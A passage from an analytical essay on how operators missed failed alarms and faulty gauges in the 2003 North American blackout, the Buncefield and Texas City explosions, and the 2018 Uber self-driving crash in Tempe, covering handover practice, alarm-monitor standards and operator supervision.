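The longer the operators went without an alarm, the more suspicious they should have been. NERC says that scores of routine alarms would have printed in 90 minutes on a typical day, and it calls the operators "complicit" for not noticing that none did. As a rough estimate, if a normal afternoon brings 40 alarms in 90 minutes and they arrive at random, the chance of a ten-minute gap starting at any given moment is about 1 in 85, and the chance of a twenty-minute gap is about 1 in 7,000. Real alarms come in bursts, so long gaps are more common than that, but a simple program that counted alarms could still have flagged the silence before the first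 big line failed. People are much worse than such a program at noticing that something has not happened, particularly when they keep having to answer the phone.

FirstEnergy's operators also had reason to know that alarms could fail. The alarm program had stopped before, though not in this way, and one employee told investigators that he was not surprised to lose it. This makes the operators easier to accuse of complacency than the Callaway crew, who were patrolling their panels. But neither inquiry gives a failure rate, so we can't work out how often they should have checked, and FirstEnergy had no procedure to make sure its operators knew whether their tools were working.

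There were other clues. Callers mentioned dead remote consoles at 14:19 and 14:25. At 14:32 scheduling staff noticed that totals on their screens were not updating. Pen recorders in the control room drew flat lines while the servers were down. Someone said "flatlining" on a recorded call at 15:01, but the Task Force found no indication that any operator reported the charts as faulty. Dekker's warning about hindsight applies here, since investigators picked these moments out of an afternoon of recordings on many telephone channels.

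No single operator had all the clues. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those who watched the lines, and the desks had separate handwritten logs. FirstEnergy had no systematic procedure for briefing incoming staff at shift changes. It also had no map board, a wall diagram of the network used in many other control rooms to show which lines are out. The Task Force considers the lack of shared information the most critical reason the operators were slow to put the clues together. NERC classes it as a contributing factor and says better communication within the control room would not have prevented the blackout. That seems too confident, because operators who had pooled what they knew by 15:20 would have had 45 minutes left to act.

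### The telephone calls

People outside the control room kept reporting trouble. At 14:32 AEP called to ask about the Star–South Canton line, which had switched off and reconnected five minutes earlier. AEP had seen the switches operate at its own end, but FirstEnergy had seen nothing. Because the line was back in service, an operator who checked its status would have found nothing wrong. At 14:51 FirstEnergy staff discussed the missing indication a little uneasily, but they had no evidence of their own and did not pursue it.

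AEP called again at 15:19, this time with confirmation from equipment at the substation. FirstEnergy's operator, whose alarm system had failed, repeated that he had received no alarm and so saw no problem. Misled by this answer, AEP decided a minute later to treat its own correct readings as a "fluke" and looked for an explanation in its equipment.

This looks like automation bias, although the operators overvalued the absence of an alarm rather than an alarm itself. Trusting the alarms was defensible at 14:32, when the only contrary evidence was one report of a brief event. It was much harder to defend at 15:19. The instruments at AEP's end of a line had recorded it switching off and on, and the alarms at FirstEnergy's end had not. This was evidence that the alarms had failed, but the operators seem to have asked only whether AEP was mistaken. If they had known that the alarms were off,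 they could have learned something about the grid from the same call, and NERC thinks they would have been more receptive to such calls.

The calls came faster after the second big line failed at 15:32. A power plant reported voltage spikes, and FirstEnergy's control centre in Reading, Pennsylvania, asked whether something had happened near Lake Erie. MISO rang about an overload. The Perry nuclear plant called three times in about ten minutes, the last time to warn that it was close to shutting down. The operators began to accept that something was wrong, but thought the problem was on somebody else's system.

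Some of the outside evidence was also misleading. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line touch a tree, but they named the wrong line. The operator's display correctly showed the line they named carrying power, so he was right in that case to believe the display over the phone report. At 15:56, when PJM called about an overload on Sammis–Star, FirstEnergy's staff still believed that AEP must have lost major equipment.

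### MISO and the trigger nobody switched back on

MISO was supposed to notice what a local control room missed. That afternoon its state estimator was out of action for a different reason.

The program normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 it produced a result whose error was too large, because its model did not include the loss of a line belonging to another utility. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger while he looked for the fault. He corrected the model, ran the state estimator by hand, and had a good result by 13:00 and a good contingency analysis by 13:07. Then he forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

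His successful test, like the Callaway lamp test and FirstEnergy's startup checks, tested the wrong thing. It showed that the program could reach an answer, but he had disabled the part that made it run again. MISO's staff considered the program still under development, but they could not tell from that that it had not run since lunchtime.

Someone noticed at about 14:40 and switched the trigger on, but by then the model was wrong about another line. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had gone out of service at 14:02 after touching a tree. Its loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system, but the state estimator could not reach a solution while the model still showed the line in service. At 15:09 an engineer suspected that the line was out, but a MISO operator wrongly told him it was working. They called PJM twenty minutes later and learned that it was out. The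 contingency analysis finally ran successfully at 15:41. The Task Force reports that both tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade, but NERC says that the contingency analysis did not work properly in automatic mode again until after the blackout.

MISO therefore did not know for about an hour and a half that its main tool was off, and after finding out, it could not fix the problem for another hour. It received signals when FirstEnergy's switches operated, but its screens showed them as changes in individual switches, and operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to. They learned that the Harding–Chamberlin line had failed when they read the log that evening. MISO also had a separate tool for monitoring key lines, but fed it outdated outage data. NERC calculates that with current data, the tool would have shown a dangerous condition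 as early as 15:10.

### How much of the blackout the alarms explain

The first three big lines failed because they touched trees. The Harding–Chamberlin line was carrying only 44% of its rated load at the time, Hanna–Juniper 88%, and Star–South Canton 93% of its emergency rating. Lines sag as they heat up, and these trees had grown so far into the space below that the lines hit them well within normal operating limits. A crew was clearing vegetation three spans away when Hanna–Juniper failed. NERC judges that if the space had been properly cleared, losing the same three lines at random within about half an hour would have been extremely unlikely.

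FirstEnergy also did not routinely use contingency analysis. Its software had been unreliable in automatic mode since 1995, so staff were expected to run it by hand whenever they had doubts about the power system. Nobody appears to have consulted it that afternoon. The Task Force faults FirstEnergy for not running an analysis when Eastlake 5, a large generating unit near Cleveland, shut down at 13:31. The alarms did not fail until 43 minutes later, so their failure cannot excuse the omission. A run after 15:05 could have shown that the grid no longer met the N-1 rule if the software was receiving current data, but investigators could not establish whether it was.

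Of the nine causes NERC names, five concern what FirstEnergy's operators could see, three concern the reliability coordinators, and one concerns trees. NERC counts something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it, so the trees are as much a cause as the alarms. It judges that the nine together were enough to produce the blackout. The Task Force also counts FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own voltage problems as a cause, but NERC treats this as a serious weakness that did not start the blackout.

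If the support staff had called the operators about the alarm failure at 14:54, the operators would have had nearly 12 minutes before the first big line, Harding–Chamberlin, failed and 72 before the cascade. They could still have monitored the grid without alarms, but they would have had to go through many separate displays repeatedly, at first on screens that took up to a minute to refresh. They would probably have found the Harding–Chamberlin failure within the half hour before the next line failed.

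The operators would then have had to act. NERC suggests that they could have considered reconnecting the line as an emergency measure, but the Task Force doubts that this would have worked with a tree in the way. Deliberately cutting off customers was more likely to work. The Task Force calculates that removing 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon, would have averted the blackout if done before the Sammis–Star line failed. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for this and could disconnect few customers remotely. Its emergency plans focused on power shortages rather than overloaded lines, and its operators had never practised an emergency on a simulator.

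The operators' actions after 15:42 are the best available evidence of how they would have responded to an earlier warning. By then they knew the alarms had failed, and they had 24 minutes to act. They sent staff to substations and decided against a full restart of the computers, which would have left them with even less information while it ran. The shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but they did not declare an emergency or cut off any customers. By that time three big lines were out and the amount of load they needed to cut was growing by the minute, so an earlier warning might have led to better decisions. Even so, it is doubtful that operators with so little preparation would have blacked out part of Cleveland because of one lost line.

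### Alarms that report their own failure

The reactor crew at Salem learned from a printer that their alarms had failed. According to NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1992), an initial account the agency had not yet verified, the overhead alarm windows froze at 7:45 p.m. At 9:26 an operator noticed an auxiliary typewriter printing an alarm for which no window had lit up. The crew traced the fault and reset the computer in less than three minutes.

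Salem's crew went 101 minutes without noticing that their alarm windows had failed, slightly longer than FirstEnergy's operators. They found out because the typewriter still worked, and its output eventually conflicted with the windows. FirstEnergy's printed alarm log stopped when the on-screen alarms did, so its operators had no such conflict to notice. The failure at Salem did no harm, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms while their lines were failing one after another.

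Salem's emergency rules also dealt poorly with silent failures. The plant was supposed to declare an Alert if it lost the overhead alarms for 15 minutes, but NRC inspectors found that operators had learned to count from the moment they discovered the loss. Counted that way, the loss lasted under three minutes, and the plant declared nothing. The following June, ten years before the blackout, the NRC warned the nuclear industry about this kind of failure in an information notice entitled "Unrecognized Loss of Control Room Annunciators".

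The Task Force pointed out that a grid operator's alarm system can also warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy had not set its system up to do so. Utilities could not be required to do this without enforceable rules. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, trace mandatory reliability rules to draft bills from as early as 1998 and credit the blackout with settling the case for them. Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in 2005, and NERC's standards became binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved them.

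The rule on alarms took much longer. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) records that NERC linked the new standards to the blackout inquiry's call for better real-time tools and to a similar recommendation after a 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California. A draft plan in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) gave companies 18 months from approval to comply. On that schedule, companies had to comply from spring 2018, more than fourteen years after the blackout.

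Under Requirement R4 of NERC's *TOP-010-1*, every transmission operator, and every organisation that balances supply and demand in an area, must have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its system operators when the alarm processor fails. An identical requirement in a companion standard covers reliability coordinators such as MISO. R4 appears to be still in force in 2026, with the same wording, in *TOP-010-1(i)*. The notification must go to the operators themselves, whereas FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to support staff.

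R4 does not specify what operators must do once they are told that their alarms have failed. A company can use logs, printouts or system specifications to show that it complies, but system specifications are evidence only that the monitor exists, not that anyone can run the grid without alarms. FirstEnergy's last 24 minutes suggest that operators need separate training to do that.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. A typical heartbeat monitor checks for a regular signal from the alarm program and warns the operators if the signal stops. The monitor must keep working if the alarm processor fails. Even then, the signal may not prove that the program can still produce alarms. FirstEnergy's frozen program passed the startup checks at 15:08 because it was, in a sense, running, and it might have passed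 a crude heartbeat check too. A more reliable monitor would send a test event to the alarm program every few minutes and warn the operators if no alarm came out.

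## Buncefield and Texas City, 2005: faulty level gauges and shift handover

In 2005, workers at a Texas refinery and an English fuel depot overfilled vessels with flammable liquid because the level gauges were wrong. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who did not know they had lost their alarms, some staff at both sites already knew the gauge was unreliable and had got used to it. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March killed 15 people and injured 180. The one at the Buncefield depot on 11 December injured more than 40 but killed nobody.

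### Buncefield: the gauge and the switch

Buncefield, near Hemel Hempstead, was the fifth-largest fuel distribution site in the UK. Tank 912, which overflowed, belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, a joint venture of Total and Chevron that Total ran from day to day. The independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board published its final report, *The Buncefield Incident*, in 2008, but it had to leave out much of what it knew about the causes because criminal proceedings were under way. The regulators supplied the missing part in the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011). (The Competent Authority is the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency acting together.)

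A gauge measured the level in Tank 912, and a computer displayed it in the control room. As the tank filled, the computer was supposed to sound up to three alarms: one at a level the supervisor chose, a "high" alarm and a "high-high" alarm. All three depended on the gauge, so none could sound if it stuck below their settings. The supervisors who ran the filling relied on these alarms to know when to act.

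The tank also had a high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, that worked independently of the gauge. If the petrol rose too far, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight hanging from the switch, tripping a circuit that sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. To test the switch without overfilling the tank, a technician raised a lever, which tripped the same circuit, and then returned the lever to horizontal.

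The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had also designed the switch to detect low levels on other tanks, where technicians tested it by lowering the lever. On Tank 912, a lowered lever disabled the switch. TAV intended a padlock to hold the lever horizontal but did not make its importance clear to customers. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, apparently thought the padlock was to stop tampering and left it off. Nobody at the depot knew that it mattered. Without the padlock, the lever could stay down after a test or drop by itself later. As with the lamp test at Callaway, a successful test gave false reassurance, but this test could also leave the switch disabled.

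| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50, Saturday | Tank 912 starts to receive unleaded petrol |
| 03:05, Sunday | The displayed level freezes |
| By 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the tank roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm button, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reported a filling rate of 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, flowed in between the time the gauge froze and the time the tank overflowed. The supervisors also did not know that the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

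More than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour spread through the still air into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. Pressing the alarm button also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

### Stuck about once a week

The gauge had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since Tank 912 came back into service after maintenance on 31 August. Supervisors often freed it themselves by "stowing" it, which meant raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell. *The Buncefield Incident* (Howard, 2013), an engineering article that shares its title with the board's report, describes Motherwell's visit reports. Engineers had adjusted stiff gears and noted that the main drum bearings needed changing, but nobody changed them. The gauge was working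 each time an engineer left, so it appeared to be fixed.

The supervisors therefore knew that the gauge stuck, but hardly anyone knew how often. They recorded only some of the failures. The repeated sticking did not appear in the depot's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent it was. Spread across eight supervisors, the 14 failures came to only a few each, which each person could treat as a nuisance. Motherwell's staff had a better view of the pattern because they kept getting called out, but they did not ask why the gauge kept sticking.

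One supervisor saw the danger of the increasingly unreliable gauging system and asked for a backup high-level switch. He presumably did not know that the existing switch was also unreliable. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot depend more on the other.

The depot had also operated tanks without working switches before. By early April 2004 staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank until the replacement switch arrived in July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had run without a switch for at least nine months. The computer display had a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, but several supervisors thought it worked.

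People knew the gauge was faulty and tolerated it, so a good handover could have passed on what they knew. It could not have warned anyone about the switch's lever, because the switch had failed without any sign.

### Which pipeline was filling which tank

Two pipelines, the Finaline and UKOP South, were delivering large batches of unleaded petrol to the depot that night. The supervisors controlled the Finaline, but staff elsewhere controlled UKOP South, which was filling Tank 912. The supervisors had no direct display showing whether UKOP South was running or how fast.

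The Competent Authority found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. It attributes this to poor handover procedures and to the control room's display, a single screen that could fully show only one tank at a time. Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The confusion may help explain why nobody reacted to the frozen reading, since a supervisor who thought the petrol was going elsewhere would have expected the level in Tank 912 to stay constant.

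Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for handover, but the company did not pay them for it. The form they filled in covered only the Finaline, so they recorded details of the UKOP lines ad hoc or not at all. The form also described conditions at the end of the shift but not what had happened during it, so it would not show that a gauge had stuck at midnight if the gauge was working again by six.

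### Texas City: what people knew before start-up

At Texas City, BP was restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The 170-foot tower separated raffinate, a mixture of hydrocarbons used partly in petrol, into a light and a heavy product. The start-up procedure required operators to keep about six and a half feet of liquid in the bottom. In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the start-up from control-system data and interviews.

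| Equipment | Purpose | What staff knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | Sent the control room a reading of the level, within the bottom 9 feet only | Operators had reported that it was inaccurate |
| Sight glass | Let someone standing at the tower see the level | It had been too dirty to read for years |
| First high-level alarm | Sounded when the transmitter read 72% | No reported fault, and it worked |
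| Second high-level alarm | Used a separate switch, set at about 7.9 feet | It had a history of problems, but nobody seems to have known that it would fail |
| Pressure control valve | Released gas during start-up | Operators had found it stuck on 26 February and again on 22 March |

Technicians could not repair the transmitter while the unit was running, because the valves that isolated it leaked. BP replaced those valves during the shutdown, but supervisors then decided the schedule left too little time to repair the transmitter, and planned to do it after the start-up.

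On 22 March a supervisor told the technicians who were checking alarms to stop, because the unit was about to start. He then initialled the start-up procedure to show that the checks were complete. Another entry recorded that all the control valves worked, although the supervisor who signed it had heard about the stuck valve. Both entries were false and would have misled anyone who consulted them.

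### "Brought in some raff"

The night lead operator started filling the tower at 02:15 from a small control room near the equipment. The first alarm sounded at 03:09 and stayed on for the rest of the start-up. He continued until the transmitter read 99%. The procedure called for 50%, but crews usually overfilled the tower because the level tended to drop later and they feared losing the flow to the furnace. The actual level was about 13 feet, already beyond the transmitter's range. He did not notice that the second alarm had not sounded, and BP had not told the operators at what level it should.

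He left at about 05:00, an hour early, after briefly describing what he had done to his supervisor and to the night board operator, who was running two other units from the central control room. He had not marked off any steps in the start-up procedure. The log for the next shift read: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the name of the unit, and to "pack" equipment was to fill it. (Elsewhere the CSB gives the entry as "Packed raff with raff", which is no clearer.)

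The day board operator arrived at 06:06, and his night colleague left 17 minutes later. They talked, but the colleague had not filled the tower and could tell him little beyond what was in the log. The night shift had filled the heat exchangers and pipework as well as the tower, but the day operator took the log entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid. He later said that, in his experience, the tower's level fell when the pumps started and filled that equipment. His misreading may therefore have made the falling level he saw that morning look more normal than it was.

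Other information was also missed or misunderstood. The shift directors ended their morning meeting understanding that the unit would not start, because its product storage tanks seemed full, but nobody told the unit's operators. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late, had no handover with the night shift, and told the crew to go ahead. The board operator then understood from a hurried conversation that he must not send heavy raffinate to storage, while the outside operators thought the instruction was about light raffinate. He therefore closed the valve that was supposed to let liquid out of the bottom of the tower, and at 09:51 the crew resumed pumping liquid in.

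At 10:47 the experienced supervisor left because of a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The other day-shift supervisor had little experience of the unit and was busy with another unit. BP's guidelines called for experienced people to be on hand at every start-up.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level that reading indicated | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
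| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter sensed how strongly the liquid buoyed up a weight. Once the liquid covered the weight completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density, not its level. Warm liquid is less dense, so the reading fell as the furnace heated the tower. Technicians had also calibrated the transmitter for the wrong density, which kept the reading below 100%. The board operator believed he was safe as long as the level stayed within the transmitter's range, so a reading stuck at 100% would have been a warning.

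At 13:14 the liquid overflowed the top of the tower into the pipe that normally carried vapour. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm also failed. Technicians had been testing it by pushing its float up with a rod, which did not reveal that the float was damaged. When the pressure spiked, the board operator noticed that the drum alarm was silent and went on treating the problem as trapped gas. Liquid then shot out of the stack, and its vapour exploded at 13:20. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near trailers close to the drum.

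### Could a better handover have made up for the instruments?

A handover could not have repaired the tower's level instruments, and the CSB concluded that the board operator had no working, accurate measure of the level. But his flow readings would have been enough to estimate it. The tower held about 154,800 gallons over 170 feet, or roughly 910 gallons per foot. Liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour, so with nothing leaving, the level would rise by about 38 feet an hour. Starting from 13 feet at 09:51, this gives 68 feet at 11:16, compared with the CSB's figure of 67.

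The outflow reading was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day when little or nothing was leaving. An operator who believed it would still have calculated that the level was rising about 30 feet an hour. Half an hour after the restart, he would have known that the level transmitter could not be right.

He had more than three hours to do this calculation. But the two flows were on separate screens, the calculation was not in the procedure, and BP had not trained operators to make it. He also thought the transmitter was accurate. If he had been told at handover that it was awaiting repair, he would have had a reason to look for another check. This would probably have helped, but it seems less likely that he would have thought of comparing the flows without training.

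The supervisors at Buncefield already knew the gauge could stick, so they had less to learn from a handover. A list of the gauge's 14 failures and an instruction to check Tank 912 every half hour could still have helped them. The gauge was stuck for two and a half hours before the petrol overflowed, long enough for several checks. But an unchanging reading didn't prove that the gauge had stuck, because road tankers could be drawing fuel from a tank while a pipeline filled it. A suspicious supervisor could have telephoned the terminal that controlled the pipeline and asked its staff to stop the flow.

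Investigators of both accidents preferred safeguards that do not need an alert operator. The British board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* started from the need to keep fuel inside the tank and called for high-integrity systems to do so. The Competent Authority repeated the lesson from an independent panel on BP's American refineries that protection should not rely on an operator responding to alarms and that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring. The CSB noted that Texas City had no system to shut off the feed automatically when the level got too high. It also cited industry guidance that ranks operating procedures as the least reliable kind of safeguard.

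Automatic protection would have been more useful than any log entry, but it moves some of the need for briefing from the control room to the technicians. Buncefield had a safeguard that was independent of the gauge and did not need an operator. It failed because the people who installed and tested it did not understand what the padlock was for.

At Texas City, the people who most needed to know that the level transmitter was faulty were those who could postpone the start-up. The CSB quotes Henry Kister, an expert on distillation towers, who advises against continuing a start-up without a reliable indication of level. The supervisors knew about the fault but went ahead because of the schedule. Warning the board operator would have been a second-best remedy, after postponing the start-up.

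### How the investigators weighed handover

The Competent Authority counts inadequate fault logging and unreliable maintenance among the most important root causes at Buncefield. It gives less weight to shift handover, citing it as one reason for the confusion about the pipelines and as a weakness that Buncefield shared with the Longford gas plant in Australia, which exploded in 1998.

The Competent Authority gives more attention to workload. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, sometimes for 84 hours in a week. They also resisted the hiring of a ninth supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay. When managers did recruit one, someone else resigned. The Competent Authority treats these conditions as pressure that made mistakes easier to make, and does not try to estimate how much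 fatigue contributed.

The CSB lists poor communication at the shift change as one of seven factors behind the overfilled tower, along with the instruments, the display, missing supervision, fatigue, training and outdated procedures. It does not rank them. It calls two communication failures critical: the vague account of what the night shift had filled and the confused instruction about where to send the product. The second probably did more damage, because it led directly to the closed valve, and a better shift log would not have prevented it.

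The CSB goes further than the British regulators on fatigue. The day board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and slept about an hour and a half less than he needed each night, which adds up to 43.5 hours of lost sleep. The night lead operator had worked 33 days in a row and the day lead operator 37. The CSB thinks fatigue probably contributed, partly because the crew kept trying to relieve the pressure without asking what was causing it. That is plausible, but the effect of fatigue is hard to separate from that of the false readings, because a well-rested operator with the same training and the same falling level on his screen might have done the same.

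The board operator at Texas City was short of help. BP estimated that running his three units in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and he was also handling a start-up. An internal review in 2001 had called for two board operators at start-ups. Two experienced technicians who could have helped him were working on a different unit.

Whether a poor handover is seen as an individual or an organisational failing affects who gets punished for it. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reported that BP announced disciplinary action against the supervisors and hourly employees directly responsible for the unit, and that a spokesman acknowledged several had lost their jobs. The CSB argued that focusing on the crew's mistakes misses the causes that matter more for prevention. It found that BP had no requirement for how operators should hand over. Most of the unit's 19 start-ups in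 the previous five years had departed from the written procedure, so the crew had learned that departing from it was normal.

In Britain, the prosecutions were against companies. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts convicted five and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge spoke of slackness, inefficiency and a more or less complacent approach to safety.

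Longford, Buncefield and Texas City all had poor handovers, but Dekker's caution applies here too. The three cases don't establish that poor handover is a major cause of accidents, because none of the investigators counted the poor handovers after which nothing went wrong.

### What a handover should include

Drawing on research by Lardner (1996), the CSB says that communication works best when people use both speech and writing, when the listener can respond, and when the company treats it as part of running the plant safely. Start-ups need particular care because the outgoing and incoming operators are more likely to understand the state of the unit differently. BP's own training material similarly recommended that each shift clearly understand what earlier shifts had done. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had studied its handovers and written a policy on them, but Texas City adopted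 neither that policy nor the training advice.

Most of the British regulators' advice must be inferred from their criticisms of Buncefield. A handover record should cover every pipeline and describe what happened during the shift as well as the situation at the end. Staff should log every significant fault, even one they seem to have fixed, and managers should review the log for patterns. Contractors should work from the same record. For detailed standards, HSE lists the final report of the Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint body of industry, trade unions and regulators.

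Taken together, this suggests a written log, a conversation between the two people who are actually changing places, and a current list of defective equipment. At Texas City an adequate log entry need not have been long:

*Tower filled to 99% on the transmitter. Exchangers and pipework also full. Outlet valve closed. First high-level alarm on, second did not sound. Transmitter inaccurate and awaiting repair. Sight glass unreadable. Check level from flows.*

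The night lead operator could have written most of this entry from his own actions. Someone would have had to tell him where the second alarm was set, and possibly that the transmitter was due for repair, so the list of defective equipment should not depend on the outgoing operator's memory. The night lead would also have had to stay until six to explain the entry to the day operator, since he was the one who knew what was in the tower.

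Finding out whether plants follow such advice is much harder, because completed paperwork is poor evidence. At Texas City, a 2004 audit found that only a quarter of the unit's operators received annual performance appraisals, although the person responsible for the appraisals had recorded 100%. BP also recorded that the unit had a programme of emergency discussion drills, but auditors in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence that it was running. At Buncefield, auditors checked whether safety systems existed but not whether anyone used them. The Competent Authority thought the accident might well not have happened if the depot had followed the loss control manual it had received from Total's head office.

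A signed handover form has the same weakness. A better way to check whether the information reached the incoming operator would be to ask him, a few minutes after the handover, which instruments are faulty and how he is compensating, and then compare his answers with the maintenance records. Explosions are too rare for a study to test whether better handovers prevent them, so it would have to count more frequent events, such as levels rising past their limits or faults lasting into a second shift without a repair order. Hospitals have been able to run trials of structured handover because harm is more common there.

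## Tempe, 2018: the duties of a test driver in a self-driving car

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its operator, an employee who sat in the driver's seat to supervise it, had been looking down at her phone. The danger was visible through the windscreen, unlike in the earlier accidents, where faulty or disconnected equipment hid it from the people on watch.

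The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators had the car's sensor data, video of the operator and records of what her phone was streaming, so they could compare her actions with her duties almost second by second.

### Four duties and one operator

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the system, employed 254 operators in Tempe for a fleet of 40 cars. Once the system was driving, its procedures gave the operator four duties:

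1. Watch the road and how the system is driving.
2. Take control in an emergency to avoid a collision.
3. Keep both hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake.
4. Notice unusual events and report them through a tablet mounted on the dashboard.

The second and third duties are useful only while the operator is performing the first. The fourth sometimes interferes with the first because it requires her to look at the tablet.

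Until the autumn of 2017, two people shared this work. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stayed ready to take over. The other sat beside the driver with a laptop and recorded anything odd. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, this co-pilot also called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base. In September and October, Uber merged the two jobs. It told investigators that the new tablet had made reporting simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. The Tempe operator began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

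The NTSB concluded that merging the two operator roles increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now occasionally had to look away from the road to make reports. On the night of the crash this extra load was small. While the car was moving, Uber's software limited her to reports that needed one or two touches, and the tablet required no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

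Losing the second operator probably mattered more. The NTSB describes the second operator as someone who could have spotted a hazard and who also reminded the first of her responsibilities. A colleague would also have seen the phone. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, as this operator did, and did so independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. Two people chatting in a car don't look away independently, but an operator would probably be less willing to stream a television show with a colleague beside her.

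### Training and supervision

Uber had trained the Tempe operator for the kind of hazard she met, whereas the Zurich centre did not regularly train its controllers in fallback mode. During Uber's three-week course, trainees practised on a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians, including ones crossing where they should not. They took a written test and a driving test, then drove on public roads with a mentor. At every shift, operators attended a briefing on the latest tests and software changes. By March 2018 the Tempe operator had spent 152 hours supervising the system and had completed the route 73 times. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

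She also knew about the ban on phones. Trainers had gone through it in her first week, she had signed a general agreement to follow the company's driving policies, and there were posters about the ban by the drivers' lounge. The NTSB criticised Uber for including the ban in a larger booklet instead of following the usual practice of having each employee sign a separate policy. Signing a separate policy might have emphasised the rule, but it is hard to believe that she streamed a show because she had not understood it.

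Supervision was much weaker. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody can work out how common phone use was. But after 18 cases in less than a year, managers should have known that the ban needed enforcing.

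Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had worked alone in the car since October 2017. Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she was watching the road.

### Safeguards that were off by design

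Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not react. In Uber's cars, this system worked while a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

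Uber's own system could brake, but not immediately in an emergency. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then delayed its planned braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber called this delay action suppression. During that second the system rechecked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over.

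When the second was up, the car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in these situations, yet the car gave her no signal when the second began, so she could only tell that she needed to act by seeing the danger herself.

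| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.5 s | Volvo's warning would have sounded | Looking down |
| 1.4 s | Volvo's automatic braking would have started | Looking down |
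| 1.2 s | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 s | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | The alert sounds | |
| 0.02 s | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 s | Impact at 39 mph | |

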